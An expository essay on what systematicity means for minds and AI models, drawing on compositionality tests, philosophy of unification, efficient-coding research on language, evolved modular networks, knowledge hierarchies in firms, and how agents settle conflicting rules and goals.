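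Tests for AI models can go wrong in the same way. SCAN, a test by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, uses 13 words to form 20,910 commands, which a network has to translate into actions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. In one version, the researchers hold back commands at random and test whether the network can translate them. Even when they hold back 98% of the commands, each test command without a conjunction still appears about eight times on average in the training data. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version tests only for weak systematicity. In a harder version, the training data includes one action word only by itself, and the network must then translate commands that combine it with other words. Other researchers have argued that a network can do well even on this version with simple tricks that need no systematic representations.

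If a network can pass a test without being systematic, we can't learn anything about its representations from whether it passes. Even if the test does require systematic behaviour, we would have to look inside a network that passed to find out whether its representations are systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that they are, but that inference relies on their theory, which a network that passed without such representations would refute.

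Failure on a good test is also ambiguous, because the network may lack systematic representations or may have them and be unable to use them. Developmental psychologists have the same difficulty with young children, who may know that a hidden toy still exists but be too distracted to look for it. In an AI system made of several components, the first might represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" systematically, and the next might discard the difference between them.

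To look inside a network, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activation patterns. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the pattern by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If a probe can tell from the pattern who loves whom, the pattern contains that information, but the network may not use it. According to Vegner and colleagues, probes can even pick up properties that were distributed in the input as random noise. A more convincing experiment is to replace the part of the pattern that seems to represent John with the corresponding part for Jim, and check whether the network now answers as if Jim were the lover. If it does so across many sentences, the part is playing the role that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

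This distinction matters just as much for Ngo's kind of systematicity. The ranger and her colleague who crammed for the exam hold the same beliefs and may give the same answers for a long time.

### Fewer things to take for granted

Philosophers of science have long debated what we gain when one theory accounts for many laws. Michael Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as given. One of his examples is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists previously had to accept three separate facts about gases: how their pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast they diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. The theory let physicists derive all three from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also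 account for the orbits of planets and the fall of stones.

He describes this kind of understanding as global. The basic laws can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, as long as they reduce the total number of things we have to take for granted. This fits Ngo's idea well, since systematicity is also supposed to be a property of an agent's whole body of knowledge. The ideas at the top of an agent's hierarchy need not seem natural to people.

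To make this precise, Friedman has to say what counts as one law. Otherwise someone could join four laws with the word "and" and claim to have reduced four to one. His answer is that laws are separate if we could have good enough grounds for accepting one that were not also good enough grounds for accepting the other. Measurements of gases give us no reason to believe Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so joining the two with "and" still leaves more than one law. We can then define the size of a set of laws as the smallest number of such separate laws that say the same thing. A law S unifies a set A if adding it makes the set smaller in this sense:

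size(A together with S) < size(A)

Newton's mechanics passes this test for the laws of gases, planets and falling bodies, but the four laws joined by "and" do not. The test's weak point is the idea of separate grounds. Friedman says he has nothing very illuminating to offer about it, and *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) argues that there are serious objections to how he uses it.

Friedman's measure and the candidate score give different results for the park ranger. Her theory narrows each of the 150 facts down to 16 possibilities, but it doesn't strictly imply any of the facts. If we read Friedman literally, she could cross nothing off her list, and adding the theory would raise the number of things she has to accept from 200 to 201. Measured in bits, her knowledge could shrink by more than half. Bits are the better measure for knowledge about animals, where general principles usually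 make things likely rather than certain. But counting laws has the advantage that the result doesn't change when we find a longer or shorter way to write a law down.

Philip Kitcher's version of the unification theory emphasises patterns of argument. On his view, we unify our beliefs when we can derive many of them by reusing a few patterns. A physicist works out the forces on a body and then calculates how it will move, whether the body is a planet or a pendulum. Similarly, the ranger can look at any odd piece of behaviour and ask how it might help the animal's relatives. This may be the closest of the philosophical accounts to Ngo's example, because it covers how a principle is used as well as its content.

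Derivation alone doesn't tell us what belongs at the top of a hierarchy. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, discusses a puzzle about a flagpole and its shadow. We can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the laws of light. We can equally well calculate the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but we don't think the shadow explains the height. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, so simplicity can't settle which length is more fundamental. We need to consider a wider range of cases, because the builders' plans account for the height of every flagpole, including those that stand in the dark and have no shadow.

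Kitcher also discusses a magician who casts a spell on some salt. The rule "all hexed salt dissolves in water" is true and implies that this salt will dissolve, although the spell has nothing to do with it. The candidate score handles this example better, because the rule "salt dissolves in water" is shorter and covers more cases.

Not everyone agrees that unification is what makes a theory explanatory. The main rival view is the causal theory associated with Wesley Salmon, and *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation* also rejects the unification account. This dispute matters less for Ngo, who needs only the idea that some minds are more unified than others.

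Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2007) argues in *Systematicity* that scientific knowledge differs from everyday knowledge mainly in being more systematic, and that this can mean at least eight things. Science may be more systematic in its descriptions, explanations or predictions, in how it defends its claims against error, in how it connects pieces of knowledge, in how far it aims at completeness, or in how it generates and presents knowledge. His book of the same title (2013) adds critical discussion as a ninth. He thinks these share only a family resemblance, so a field may become more systematic in one respect and stay the same in others.

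Hoyningen-Huene's idea of connectedness is the closest to Ngo's. A historian and a journalist may write articles with much the same message about the same month of politics, but the historian's article has footnotes that connect it to other knowledge. Hoyningen-Huene also insists on comparing only knowledge of the same subject, because detectives on the trail of a serial criminal may well be more systematic than scientists in a loosely organised field. The candidate score needed the same restriction.

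If he is right that the word covers a loose family of properties, we should be suspicious of any attempt to measure systematicity with a single number. But Ngo's claim doesn't depend on all nine properties. An agent could become more systematic in Ngo's sense without aiming at complete knowledge or defending its beliefs more carefully.

### Where the definitions disagree

For each definition, the table gives a system that does well by that standard and badly by another.

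| Definition | What makes a system more systematic | A system that does well by it | Where that system does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's hierarchy | It could rederive more of its knowledge from simple principles | A tide-predicting machine | Compositional systematicity: it can't represent the sea pulling on the moon |
| Candidate score | Its theory would save more bits | A ranger who crammed a theory and never uses it | Kitcher's unification: he doesn't apply the same pattern of argument to different cases |
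| Compositional systematicity (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | Its parts can exchange roles | A database that can record anyone as the employer of anyone else | Ngo's hierarchy: no entry follows from the others |
| Hadley's weak level | It handles new combinations of words in familiar positions | A program with separate lists of subjects and objects | Hadley's strong level: it fails when a word moves from one list to the other |
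| Deep systematicity | Similar things have similar representations | A network that places hamsters near mice but has no concept of rodents | Ngo's hierarchy: it has no principle from which to derive facts about either |
| Unification (Friedman) | It has fewer independent laws to accept | A theory with one law that is longer than the ten it replaces | Candidate score: the theory costs more bits than it saves |
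| Dimensions of systematicity (Hoyningen-Huene) | It is more orderly in one or more of nine respects | A telephone directory, which is complete and in order | Ngo's hierarchy: nobody can work out one number from the rest |

Because of these disagreements, evidence for one kind of systematicity doesn't automatically support claims about another. For example, a network's success on a test with "John" and "Mary" is relevant to Ngo's claim, because general principles need slots that new cases can fill. But it doesn't show that the network has any general principles about the world.

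### Modularity, coherence and similarity

Systematicity is different from modularity, which is the division of a system into parts with many connections inside them and few between them. Suppose the ranger had one store of knowledge for birds and another for mammals, and each contained its own version of the idea that animals help their relatives. Her mind would be highly modular, but less systematic than one in which a single principle covered both. A principle that applies everywhere needs connections to everything, which tends to make a system less modular. Still, a system may be both systematic and modular, just as the organisation in Ngo's analogy may have many departments even though it has few competing power blocs.

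Coherence, or freedom from contradiction, is also distinct from systematicity. The ranger's original 200 facts were coherent, since facts about badgers rarely contradict facts about owls. And a very systematic body of knowledge can be incoherent. The logician Gottlob Frege derived much of arithmetic from a handful of basic laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that these laws led to a contradiction. A hierarchy can make such a failure worse, because an error at the top affects everything below it.

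Researchers also compare the representations of different neural networks, but similarity between networks doesn't show that either is systematic. Two people who have memorised the same phrase book have very similar representations of it. Systematic representations can also differ from each other. For example, two physicists can derive the same motions, one using forces and the other using energies. Both have highly systematic knowledge, but they organise it differently. If more capable models came to resemble one another, they might have discovered the same principles or just memorised the same text.

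### Testing for each kind

Ngo's kind of systematicity is hard to detect because the agent may keep its facts as well as the theory that implies them. To find out what the ranger has learned, we have to ask about a species that is new to her or change one of her beliefs, since she could already answer questions about her old animals. For example, if she finds out that two squirrels she took for sisters are unrelated, she should expect fewer alarm calls when one of them is in danger. A ranger who uses the theory should make this change without anyone pointing out the connection, but her colleague probably won't.

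The candidate score requires a fixed set of facts and a way to count bits. With a language model, researchers can measure −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, first without the principle and then with it added to the text the model reads. If the result falls from 20 bits to 4, the model can use the principle to predict that fact. But a model that already relied on the principle would gain nothing from reading it again, so the most systematic model could show the smallest improvement. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented principles, such as the laws of a fictional planet, which no model can have learned in advance.

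Tests for deep systematicity are simpler. Researchers can measure the distances between a network's activation patterns and compare them with how similar people judge the same things to be. Unification is harder to test, but researchers can disable parts of a network and count how many answers change. Damaging a principle in a unified system should change many answers, while damaging an entry in a phrase book should change only one. Here too, the stored copies may hide the loss unless the questions are new. Many answers could also change because the researchers damaged something else, such as the network's ability to read the question. Under Hoyningen-Huene's account, researchers would measure explanation, connectedness and the rest separately, without adding up the results.

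Compositional systematicity has the most developed tests. The researcher decides which words appear in which positions during training, then tests the network on sentences that require one of Hadley's levels. This method depends on knowing everything in the training data. Nobody outside the companies that build large language models knows exactly what text the models were trained on, and it is hard to rule out that a supposedly new combination appeared somewhere among trillions of words. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity in behaviour to models they have trained themselves.

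## Does efficient information transfer favour systematic representations?

Ngo expected principles of efficient information transfer to make intelligent minds more systematic. We can test this idea on languages, circuits and firms, whose parts also have to exchange information efficiently. Researchers have studied which arrangements help them do so.

Suppose one part of a system has to signal to another which object it has detected, and the objects come in 10 colours and 10 shapes. They could use 100 arbitrary names, such as "dap" for a blue square and "mib" for a blue circle, or a two-part code, with one word for the colour and one for the shape. The arbitrary names need a dictionary of 100 entries, while the two-part code needs only 20. But if all the objects are equally common, a message in either code conveys log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, because it identifies one of 100 objects. Shannon's limit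 is therefore no reason to prefer the two-part code.

If we want the shortest messages, the two-part code can even be worse. Suppose objects come in two colours and two shapes, 90% are blue, and 90% are square regardless of colour. A code with one binary digit for colour and one for shape always takes 2 digits. A Huffman code, which assigns shorter codewords to more common things, might use 0 for a blue square, 10 for a blue circle, 110 for a green square and 111 for a green circle. Its messages average 1.29 digits, but "0" has no separate parts for "blue" and "square".

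The two-part code saves memory, and the saving grows quickly as features are added. For six features with 10 values each, a code with one part per feature needs 60 entries, while arbitrary names need a million. So whether efficiency favours systematic codes depends on which resource we measure.

### What a listener has to remember

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, count the cost of prediction. People hear speech one sound at a time, predict what comes next, and have limited memory for doing so. Futrell and Hahn therefore ask which codes require a listener to carry the least information from the past into the future. Their measure is called predictive information:

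E = I[past : future]

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. We can also calculate E by giving the listener a longer and longer memory. Let hₙ be the listener's average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, when they remember the previous n − 1 symbols, and let h be the uncertainty that remains however much they remember. Then

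E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

For example, if h₁ is 4 bits, h₂ is 3.2 and every later value is 3, then E = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 bits. E is low when a short memory predicts almost as well as a long one. E does not measure how unpredictable the messages are overall, so a code can have a low E and still convey a lot of information.

To see why this favours systematic codes, consider two ways to name four objects with two letters each:

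| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | ac | ac |
| Blue circle | ad | ad |
| Green square | bc | bd |
| Green circle | bd | bc |

In code A, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Code B is the same except that c and d swap meanings after b. Suppose three-quarters of objects are blue and, whatever their colour, three-quarters are square. With code A, the second letter is c, meaning square, three times out of four whichever letter came first, so a listener who forgets the first letter predicts the second just as well. With code B, c follows a three times out of four but follows b only one time in four. A listener's uncertainty about the second letter is then 0.811 bits if they remember the first letter and 0.954 bits if they forget it. The difference, 0.143 bits, is the information about the second letter that the listener must carry over from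 the first.

Futrell and Hahn prove this for two-letter codes in general in their supplement. They compare only codes that give every meaning its own string, so h is the same for all of them. The other terms reduce to a constant plus a term that depends only on the mutual information between the two letters. The best code therefore divides the meanings into two features that are as independent as possible and uses one letter for each feature.

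They also used a computer to check every code for a slightly larger case. The meanings were the outcomes of three independent, weighted coin flips, and the names were the eight three-letter strings that can be made from a and b, which gives 40,320 possible codes. The codes with the lowest predictive information were exactly those in which each letter gives the outcome of one coin. These codes had 2 bits, compared with 2.17 for an arbitrary code that Futrell and Hahn use as an example. Keeping track of one's place in the repeating cycle of four symbols (three letters and the marker between words) takes 2 bits, so nothing about the coins has to be remembered.

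### When features go together

The result changes if the features are correlated. Suppose that blue and green objects are equally common, but three-quarters of the blue ones are squares and three-quarters of the green ones are circles. With code A, the first letter now helps to predict the second, and the listener has to carry 0.189 bits. With code B, c follows either first letter three times out of four, so the listener has nothing to carry. Code B looked perverse before, but its second letter now has a sensible meaning. The letter c means that the object has the usual shape for its colour, and d means that it doesn't.

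In the simulation with three coins, Futrell and Hahn made the outcomes of two coins tend to match. When this correlation was weak, the best code still had a letter for each coin. As it became stronger, the best code expressed those two coins jointly, as a single unit with no meaningful parts. Futrell and Hahn think this is why ordinary words are arbitrary. Fur, whiskers and four legs tend to occur together, so English has one word, "cat", and no part of it means "furry". Whether there is one cat or several has little to do with these features, so English marks it separately, with an "s".

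This makes it hard to use the result to support Ngo's claim. In his example, the theory of evolution helps the park ranger because it connects facts that go together, such as close kinship and risky alarm calls. A code with low predictive information groups strongly correlated features into one unit and doesn't have to represent why they are correlated. It separates features that vary independently, which helps build new combinations, but we can't derive independent facts from one another.

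Futrell and Hahn find a kind of hierarchy. For codes of three letters, they prove that the order of the letters affects efficiency only through the mutual information between the first and the last, so the two least related features should go at the ends. In longer codes, a dependency among letters reduces efficiency more the further it stretches. They simulated meanings with six features in two groups of three. In each group, two features were strongly correlated with each other (1.32 bits), and that pair was weakly correlated with the third (0.37 bits). The two groups were almost unrelated (0.07 bits). The best codes kept each pair together inside its group and each group together inside the message, much as "the big dog" stays together inside "the big dog chased a small cat".

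These savings matter more in long messages. Futrell and Hahn prove that when a source with a limited number of internal states produces a message in its natural order, the average information a listener must remember stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the message's length. If the symbols are put in a random order, this average generally grows in proportion to the length. But the hierarchy consists of phrases within phrases, and a phrase such as "the small cat" can't be derived from the sentence that contains it.

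### Tests on real languages

Futrell and Hahn took vocabulary lists from 61 languages and rearranged the sounds within each word while keeping it roughly pronounceable, so that "fasted" might become "sefdat". In all 61 languages, the real words had lower predictive information than the scrambled ones. In English, for example, the real words had 8.10 bits and the scrambled ones had 9.77.

They then looked at noun endings in Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian, Latin and Turkish. Hungarian is a clear example of a systematic language: "ember" is a person, "emberek" is people, "embernek" is to the person, and "embereknek" is to the people. For each language, they generated 10,000 versions with the meanings of the forms shuffled, 10,000 in which only forms of equal length could swap meanings, and 10,000 with the letters out of order. The real endings had lower predictive information than most versions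 of every kind. The effect was weakest in Latin, where about 13% of the versions with freely shuffled meanings had lower predictive information than the real language. Latin endings are also the least systematic of the five, because a single ending often expresses several things. In adjective–noun pairs from 12 languages, the real pairs also had lower predictive information than a large majority of the scrambled ones.

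Word order gave a more demanding test, because Futrell and Hahn could compare orders that real languages use. English speakers say "the three cute cats", while Spanish speakers put the adjective last. In its account of the research, Saarland University (2025), where Hahn works, illustrates a bad order with the German equivalent of "green five the cars". Futrell and Hahn calculated the predictive information of every possible order of article, number, adjective and noun. Orders with lower predictive information tended to be more common across the world's languages, with a correlation of −0.69. They took the phrase frequencies from German text, but other sources gave a similar trend.

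Most of these comparisons are with random scrambles, and nearly any sensible language would beat those. The results show that real languages have low predictive information, but they don't show that limited memory is the cause. Futrell and Hahn leave that question open and suggest several possible causes, including the difficulty of learning long-distance patterns. Their measure also gives a sentence and its reverse the same score, so it can't explain why speakers tend to mention familiar things first.

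An important implication for AI is that text is already organised in a way that makes prediction easy. Futrell and Hahn suggest that this is partly why language models work so well. If so, a model may have separate representations of "three" and "cats" because English separates them, however hard or easy it is to move information around inside the model.

### Learning a language and using it

A language's structure may also come from how people pass it on. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) used simulations of rational learners and laboratory experiments with people. They concluded that structure arises from a trade-off between learners' preference for languages they can describe briefly and the need for enough distinct expressions to communicate.

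The 100 coloured shapes show why a language must be both easy to learn and useful for communication to favour a systematic code. If only ease of learning mattered, the best language would have a single word for everything, and its messages would convey 0 bits. If only distinct expressions mattered, 100 arbitrary names would be good enough. A two-part code with 20 entries is easy to learn and still distinguishes all the objects. Futrell and Hahn's result also depends on communication, which they build in by requiring each meaning to have its own string. Without that rule, a one-word language would have had less predictive information than any useful one.

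Kirby and colleagues also showed that the strength of the two pressures depends on the social setting. For example, we would expect newcomers to a trade to have more trouble with a large set of arbitrary names than two coworkers who have already learned the names and used them for twenty years.

The parts of a neural network are more like the two colleagues, because training adjusts the part that sends a signal and the part that receives it at the same time. They can end up with almost any code for common cases. A systematic code has a clear advantage when the receiving part, like Hadley's learners, has to handle combinations that were rare or absent in training. Training still isn't guaranteed to find such a code, because failing on a combination doesn't raise the loss if the training data never includes it.

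### The cost of connections

Brains also need material to build connections between neurons and energy to run them, and signals take longer to travel along longer connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether such demands would make networks modular.

Clune and colleagues evolved small networks on a computer. Each network received a pattern on eight pixels, like a tiny retina, and had to answer whether there was an "object" on both the left half and the right half. An object was any of a set of patterns chosen in advance, and the sets for the two halves differed slightly. Each network answered for all 256 possible patterns, and networks that did well tended to leave more offspring, which were copies with random changes to their connections. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, and the researchers ran each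 version of the experiment 50 times.

In one version, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with short connections, measured by the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection length counted in only a quarter of the selection decisions, so that correct answers remained more important.

Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected in a random network, using the grouping that gives the highest score. Two equal clusters with no connections between them would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median Q was 0.42 for networks with a connection cost and 0.18 for those without. When the researchers split each network into its two most separate parts, the left and right pixels fell into different parts in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and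 in none of the runs without one.

The cost didn't make the networks worse at the task. The median network got every pattern right with the cost and 98% right without it. To find out why modularity needed a cost, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at both high and low modularity, so selection for correct answers alone didn't favour either. But the perfect networks with the lowest costs were all modular.

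The modular networks also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took networks that could already detect whether there were objects on both sides and gave them a new task, detecting whether there was an object on either side. Networks with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, and those without needed 65. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. A network with a separate detector for each side can keep the detectors and change only how it combines their outputs.

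Connection costs also increased modularity on a problem that doesn't divide neatly, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on, so the task's structure was not the only cause of modularity. Networks evolved with a cost were less modular on this problem than on the original one, but still more modular than networks evolved without a cost.

### Modules and principles

The networks in this experiment became modular but not systematic in Ngo's sense. The left and right detectors could each work without a general concept of an object from which the network could derive the patterns on both sides.

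Connection costs might even discourage shared principles. Suppose both halves of a network could use the same small circuit, which has four connections of length 1. Clune and colleagues defined the cost as the sum of the squared connection lengths, so a second copy would add 4. If a connection to the existing copy had to be 3 units long, it would add 9, so the network with the lower total would store the circuit twice. If the circuit were large enough or the distance short enough, sharing would add less.

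*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) comes a little closer to Ngo's claim. In its simulations, networks evolved a hierarchical organisation of modules when connections were penalised, but not without the penalty, even if the task had a hierarchical structure. Hierarchy also made the networks adapt faster to new environments, beyond the benefit of modularity. This is evidence that hierarchy can arise by default in systems under pressure to limit their connections.

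However, this is a hierarchy of connections, in which small modules form parts of larger ones. In a network that has to combine the results of several yes-or-no comparisons, one module might do the comparisons and a later module might combine the answers, so the later module depends on the earlier one. In Ngo's hierarchy, the dependence runs the other way, since an agent could rederive the lower representations from the ones at the top. A vision system could have ordered stages, from edges to shapes to faces, and still contain no principle from which anyone could work out what a new face will look like.

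### Who knows what in a firm

Economists have asked similar questions about the organisations in Ngo's analogy. Garicano (2000) argues in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that a hierarchy is natural when it is costly to match problems with the people who know how to solve them. Workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rarer or harder ones up to specialists.

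We can see how this works with some invented numbers. A firm has 10 workers, and each meets 100 problems a month. Four common kinds of problem account for 80 of them, and 16 rare kinds account for the other 20. It takes one person one hour a month to keep up with one kind of problem. If a worker has to ask a specialist, the question takes 15 minutes of paid time altogether. The firm could organise its knowledge in several ways:

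| Arrangement | Hours spent learning | Hours spent on questions | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker learns all 20 kinds | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Workers learn the common kinds, a specialist learns the rare ones | 56 | 50 | 106 |
| Workers learn the rare kinds, a specialist learns the common ones | 164 | 200 | 364 |

The second arrangement takes the least time because only one person has to learn the rare kinds of problem, and the firm handles only 200 questions. Putting the common problems at the top would produce 800 questions. The advantage depends on communication being quick. If each question took an hour, the second arrangement would take 256 hours, and it would be better to teach everyone everything.

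There is some evidence that real firms work like this. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard found that the earnings and organisation of American lawyers generally fitted a model of this kind. They used the model to estimate that organising legal work hierarchically raises its output by at least 30%, so the figure depends on the model being accurate.

So there is a good case that efficient organisations are hierarchical, as Ngo's analogy suggests, but this hierarchy is nearly the reverse of the one he describes. The people at the bottom know what applies most often, and those at the top know the exceptions. In the example, the specialist's 16 rare kinds of problem may have nothing in common. If so, nobody could use them to rederive the four common kinds, and the firm would score badly on systematicity despite being hierarchical.

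A defender of the analogy might reply that experts can solve unusual problems because they understand general principles. A senior lawyer who has never seen a particular dispute may still know what the relevant laws are for. This is plausible, so suppose that the specialist replaces the 16 rare kinds with one principle that covers them all and takes 5 hours a month to keep up. The hierarchy now takes 40 + 5 + 50 = 95 hours. But if every worker learned the principle too, there would be no questions, and the total would be 10 × (4 + 5) = 90 hours. The firm's knowledge would then be more systematic than before, but this hierarchy of ideas would make the hierarchy of people unnecessary.

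### Do large neural networks meet these conditions?

The research on languages depends on the channel being narrow. Futrell and Hahn point out that their proof for two-letter codes allows a trivial solution if there are at least as many symbols as meanings. With 100 symbols for 100 coloured shapes, the first symbol can identify the object by itself and the second can always be the same, so the code needs no systematic structure. The channel from one layer of a large neural network to the next can be very wide. A pattern of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, while identifying one of the 100 coloured shapes takes 6.64 bits. Less of that capacity is usable in practice, because the same pattern has to carry everything else the network is using, and later layers have to be able to read it. If many parts of a language model communicate through a shared workspace, that workspace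 would be a narrower channel.

Limited memory is also less of a constraint for AI models than for people. A person listening to a long sentence keeps only a small part of it in mind. Most current language models keep the activation patterns for every earlier word within a long stretch of text and can use them to predict the next word, so they don't have to compress the past into a short summary. But they still have to learn which earlier words matter, and Futrell and Hahn note that networks have difficulty learning languages in which related elements are far apart. Even a network with plenty of memory may therefore learn some codes more easily than others.

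The research on circuits and firms relies on constraints that mostly don't apply to artificial neural networks. Ordinary training doesn't penalise the length or number of a network's connections. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the connected units are. A network also has little difficulty matching a problem with the unit that can solve it, because every unit in a standard layer receives the whole activation pattern at once. The workers in Garicano's model, by contrast, need a hierarchy because they can't put every question to everyone.

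The condition that large networks meet best is that the world has separable parts. Colours, shapes, sizes, numbers and positions can combine in so many ways that even an enormous network can't store a separate answer for each. Twelve features with 10 values each make a trillion combinations, while Chinchilla has 70 billion weights. An agent that has to deal with most of those combinations needs representations with parts it can reuse, no matter how few resources its internal communication takes. That is a strong reason to expect compositional systematicity from models that cope with a wide range of situations. But an agent can reuse its representations of colour and shape in many combinations without having any principle for working out which colours and shapes go together.

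## Does settling internal conflicts favour systematic representations?

Ngo's comparison of minds with organisations also covers conflict. He would expect an intelligent agent to settle its internal conflicts by appealing to general principles. An agent that settles its conflicts will be more coherent, in that it will contradict itself less often. But people, courts and markets settle conflicts in many ways, some of which don't involve general principles.

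### What can conflict inside one agent

An agent's predictions can conflict with each other, and so can its rules and its goals. A first-aider who stops at a road accident could face all three kinds of conflict. The driver is slurring his words, so she thinks he may be drunk, but the windscreen is cracked, so he may have a head injury. If he is drunk he should improve over the next few hours, and if he is injured he may get worse, so her two guesses lead to opposite predictions. She has also learned never to move an injured person and always to get people away from a burning car, and she can't follow both rules if the car catches fire. She also wants both to stay with the driver and to get home to her children, and these goals would conflict even if she knew exactly what would happen either way.

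Conflicts between predictions are the easiest to settle, because the agent can wait and see what happens. Suppose our park ranger has two ways to forecast whether the badgers will come out tonight. One is based on the warm weather and gives a probability of 80%, and the other is based on the bright moon and gives 30%. If she trusts both methods equally, she can average them and say 55%. If the badgers do come out, she should then trust each method in proportion to the probability it gave to that outcome, so the warm-weather method gets a weight of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73 and the moonlight method gets 0.27. If the two methods give the same forecasts the next night, her weighted average will be about 66%. By repeating this, she always has a single consistent forecast and relies more on whichever method works better, without having to find out why warmth or moonlight matters to badgers.

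Ordinary training already settles some conflicts between a network's predictions and its data. Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, pointed to Oliver Richardson's work on diagrams that can represent inconsistent beliefs. In these diagrams, reducing a model's training loss amounts to reducing an inconsistency. Training therefore creates pressure to remove contradictions that lead to bad predictions, but not those that never affect a prediction in the training data.

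Even very intelligent people leave some conflicts unsettled. General relativity and quantum mechanics are incompatible in extreme conditions, such as at the centre of a black hole, and physicists use each theory where it works. Ngo thinks we should allow for degrees of truth in cases like this, since on a strict view general relativity is simply false.

When rules or goals conflict, there is nothing like the badgers to settle the matter. The first-aider can check whether the driver got better, but she can't find out by observation how much her children matter compared with a stranger. Ngo's argument about conflict is mainly about cases like this.

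### Why an unsettled conflict might matter

Ngo (2023) gave an early version of the argument in *Value systematization*. He argued that someone with two moral rules that sometimes clash has no well-defined way to deal with the clashes. If she comes to see both rules as special cases of something broader, she can use it to decide between them and to answer questions they left open, such as what counts as lying.

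Ngo's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Many people who live by moral rules think it is right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards one person, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They also think there is no moral difference between doing something with a lever and doing it with your hands. These three judgements are hard to reconcile. A philosopher might try to do so by pointing out that pushing uses a person as a means of stopping the trolley, while pulling the lever doesn't. Ngo says that settling conflicts by doing moral philosophy is basically the same thing as systematizing.

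An agent that doesn't settle its internal conflicts may lose money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with C, it will pay £1 for B, another £1 for A and a third to get C back, so it ends up with the item it started with and £3 less.

The agent could avoid such losses by deciding each unclear case arbitrarily and sticking to its decision, but its concepts would then become much more complex. Ngo gives the example of an agent that cares about a particular gear in a machine. If the gear keeps losing atoms and gaining new ones, no clear line separates it from a different gear, so the agent would need a long list of arbitrary decisions about what counts as the same one. "The gear that moves the piston" may have a much simpler definition, so an agent that prefers simplicity might come to care about whichever gear does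 that instead.

Unclear rules also take time to apply. Ngo mentions religious scholars who endlessly debate how each rule in a holy book applies to modern life. Working out what follows from broad principles takes time too, but Ngo argues that an agent can do this once, remember the answer and use it many times.

He argues that an agent will systematize its values insofar as it values simplicity, which he thinks most agents do strongly, and insofar as it wants well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. A commenter accepted that this can happen but, arguing that "the simplest values are no values, after all," doubted that the preference for simplicity is usually strong enough to override the values it would replace.

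### Twenty rules on one scale

A common standard can make conflicts much easier to handle. Suppose the first-aider has learned 20 rules and any two of them might clash, which makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. She could memorise a verdict for each pair. Or she could give each rule a weight and follow the heavier one whenever two clash, which takes only 20 numbers. A 21st rule would require 20 more verdicts but only one more weight.

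The scale also prevents cycles, in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. If she settled every pair by tossing a coin, any three rules would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. Twenty rules contain 1,140 groups of three, so she could expect about 285 cycles. Weights rule them out because if 9 is more than 7 and 7 is more than 4, then 9 is more than 4.

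Her 20 weights make her more coherent and leave her less to remember, but they don't make her systematic in Ngo's sense. Although the weights use the same units, each is a separate fact about her priorities, so someone who knew 19 of them couldn't work out the last one.

### Three judges who contradict themselves

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a case that comes closer to supporting Ngo. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. Under the law, he owes damages if and only if the contract was valid and he broke it.

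| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority view is that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This is known as the discursive dilemma. If an AI system took the majority answer of three of its components on each of these questions, it could contradict itself in the same way, even though none of its components did.

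The court can restore consistency by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from them, which makes the defendant liable. This looks like a small version of Ngo's hierarchy, with a few simple judgements at the top and others that follow from them. The method also scales well, since judges could settle 1,000 rulings with 10 votes if the rulings all followed from 10 independent questions.

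But the judges could also be consistent without starting from the premises. They could let one judge decide everything, or they could vote on the questions in any order, as long as earlier votes bind later ones. Suppose they first decide that the defendant isn't liable, and then that the contract was valid. They now have to say that he didn't break it, although two of the three think he did. These verdicts are consistent, but if the judges had started with the premises, they would have found him liable.

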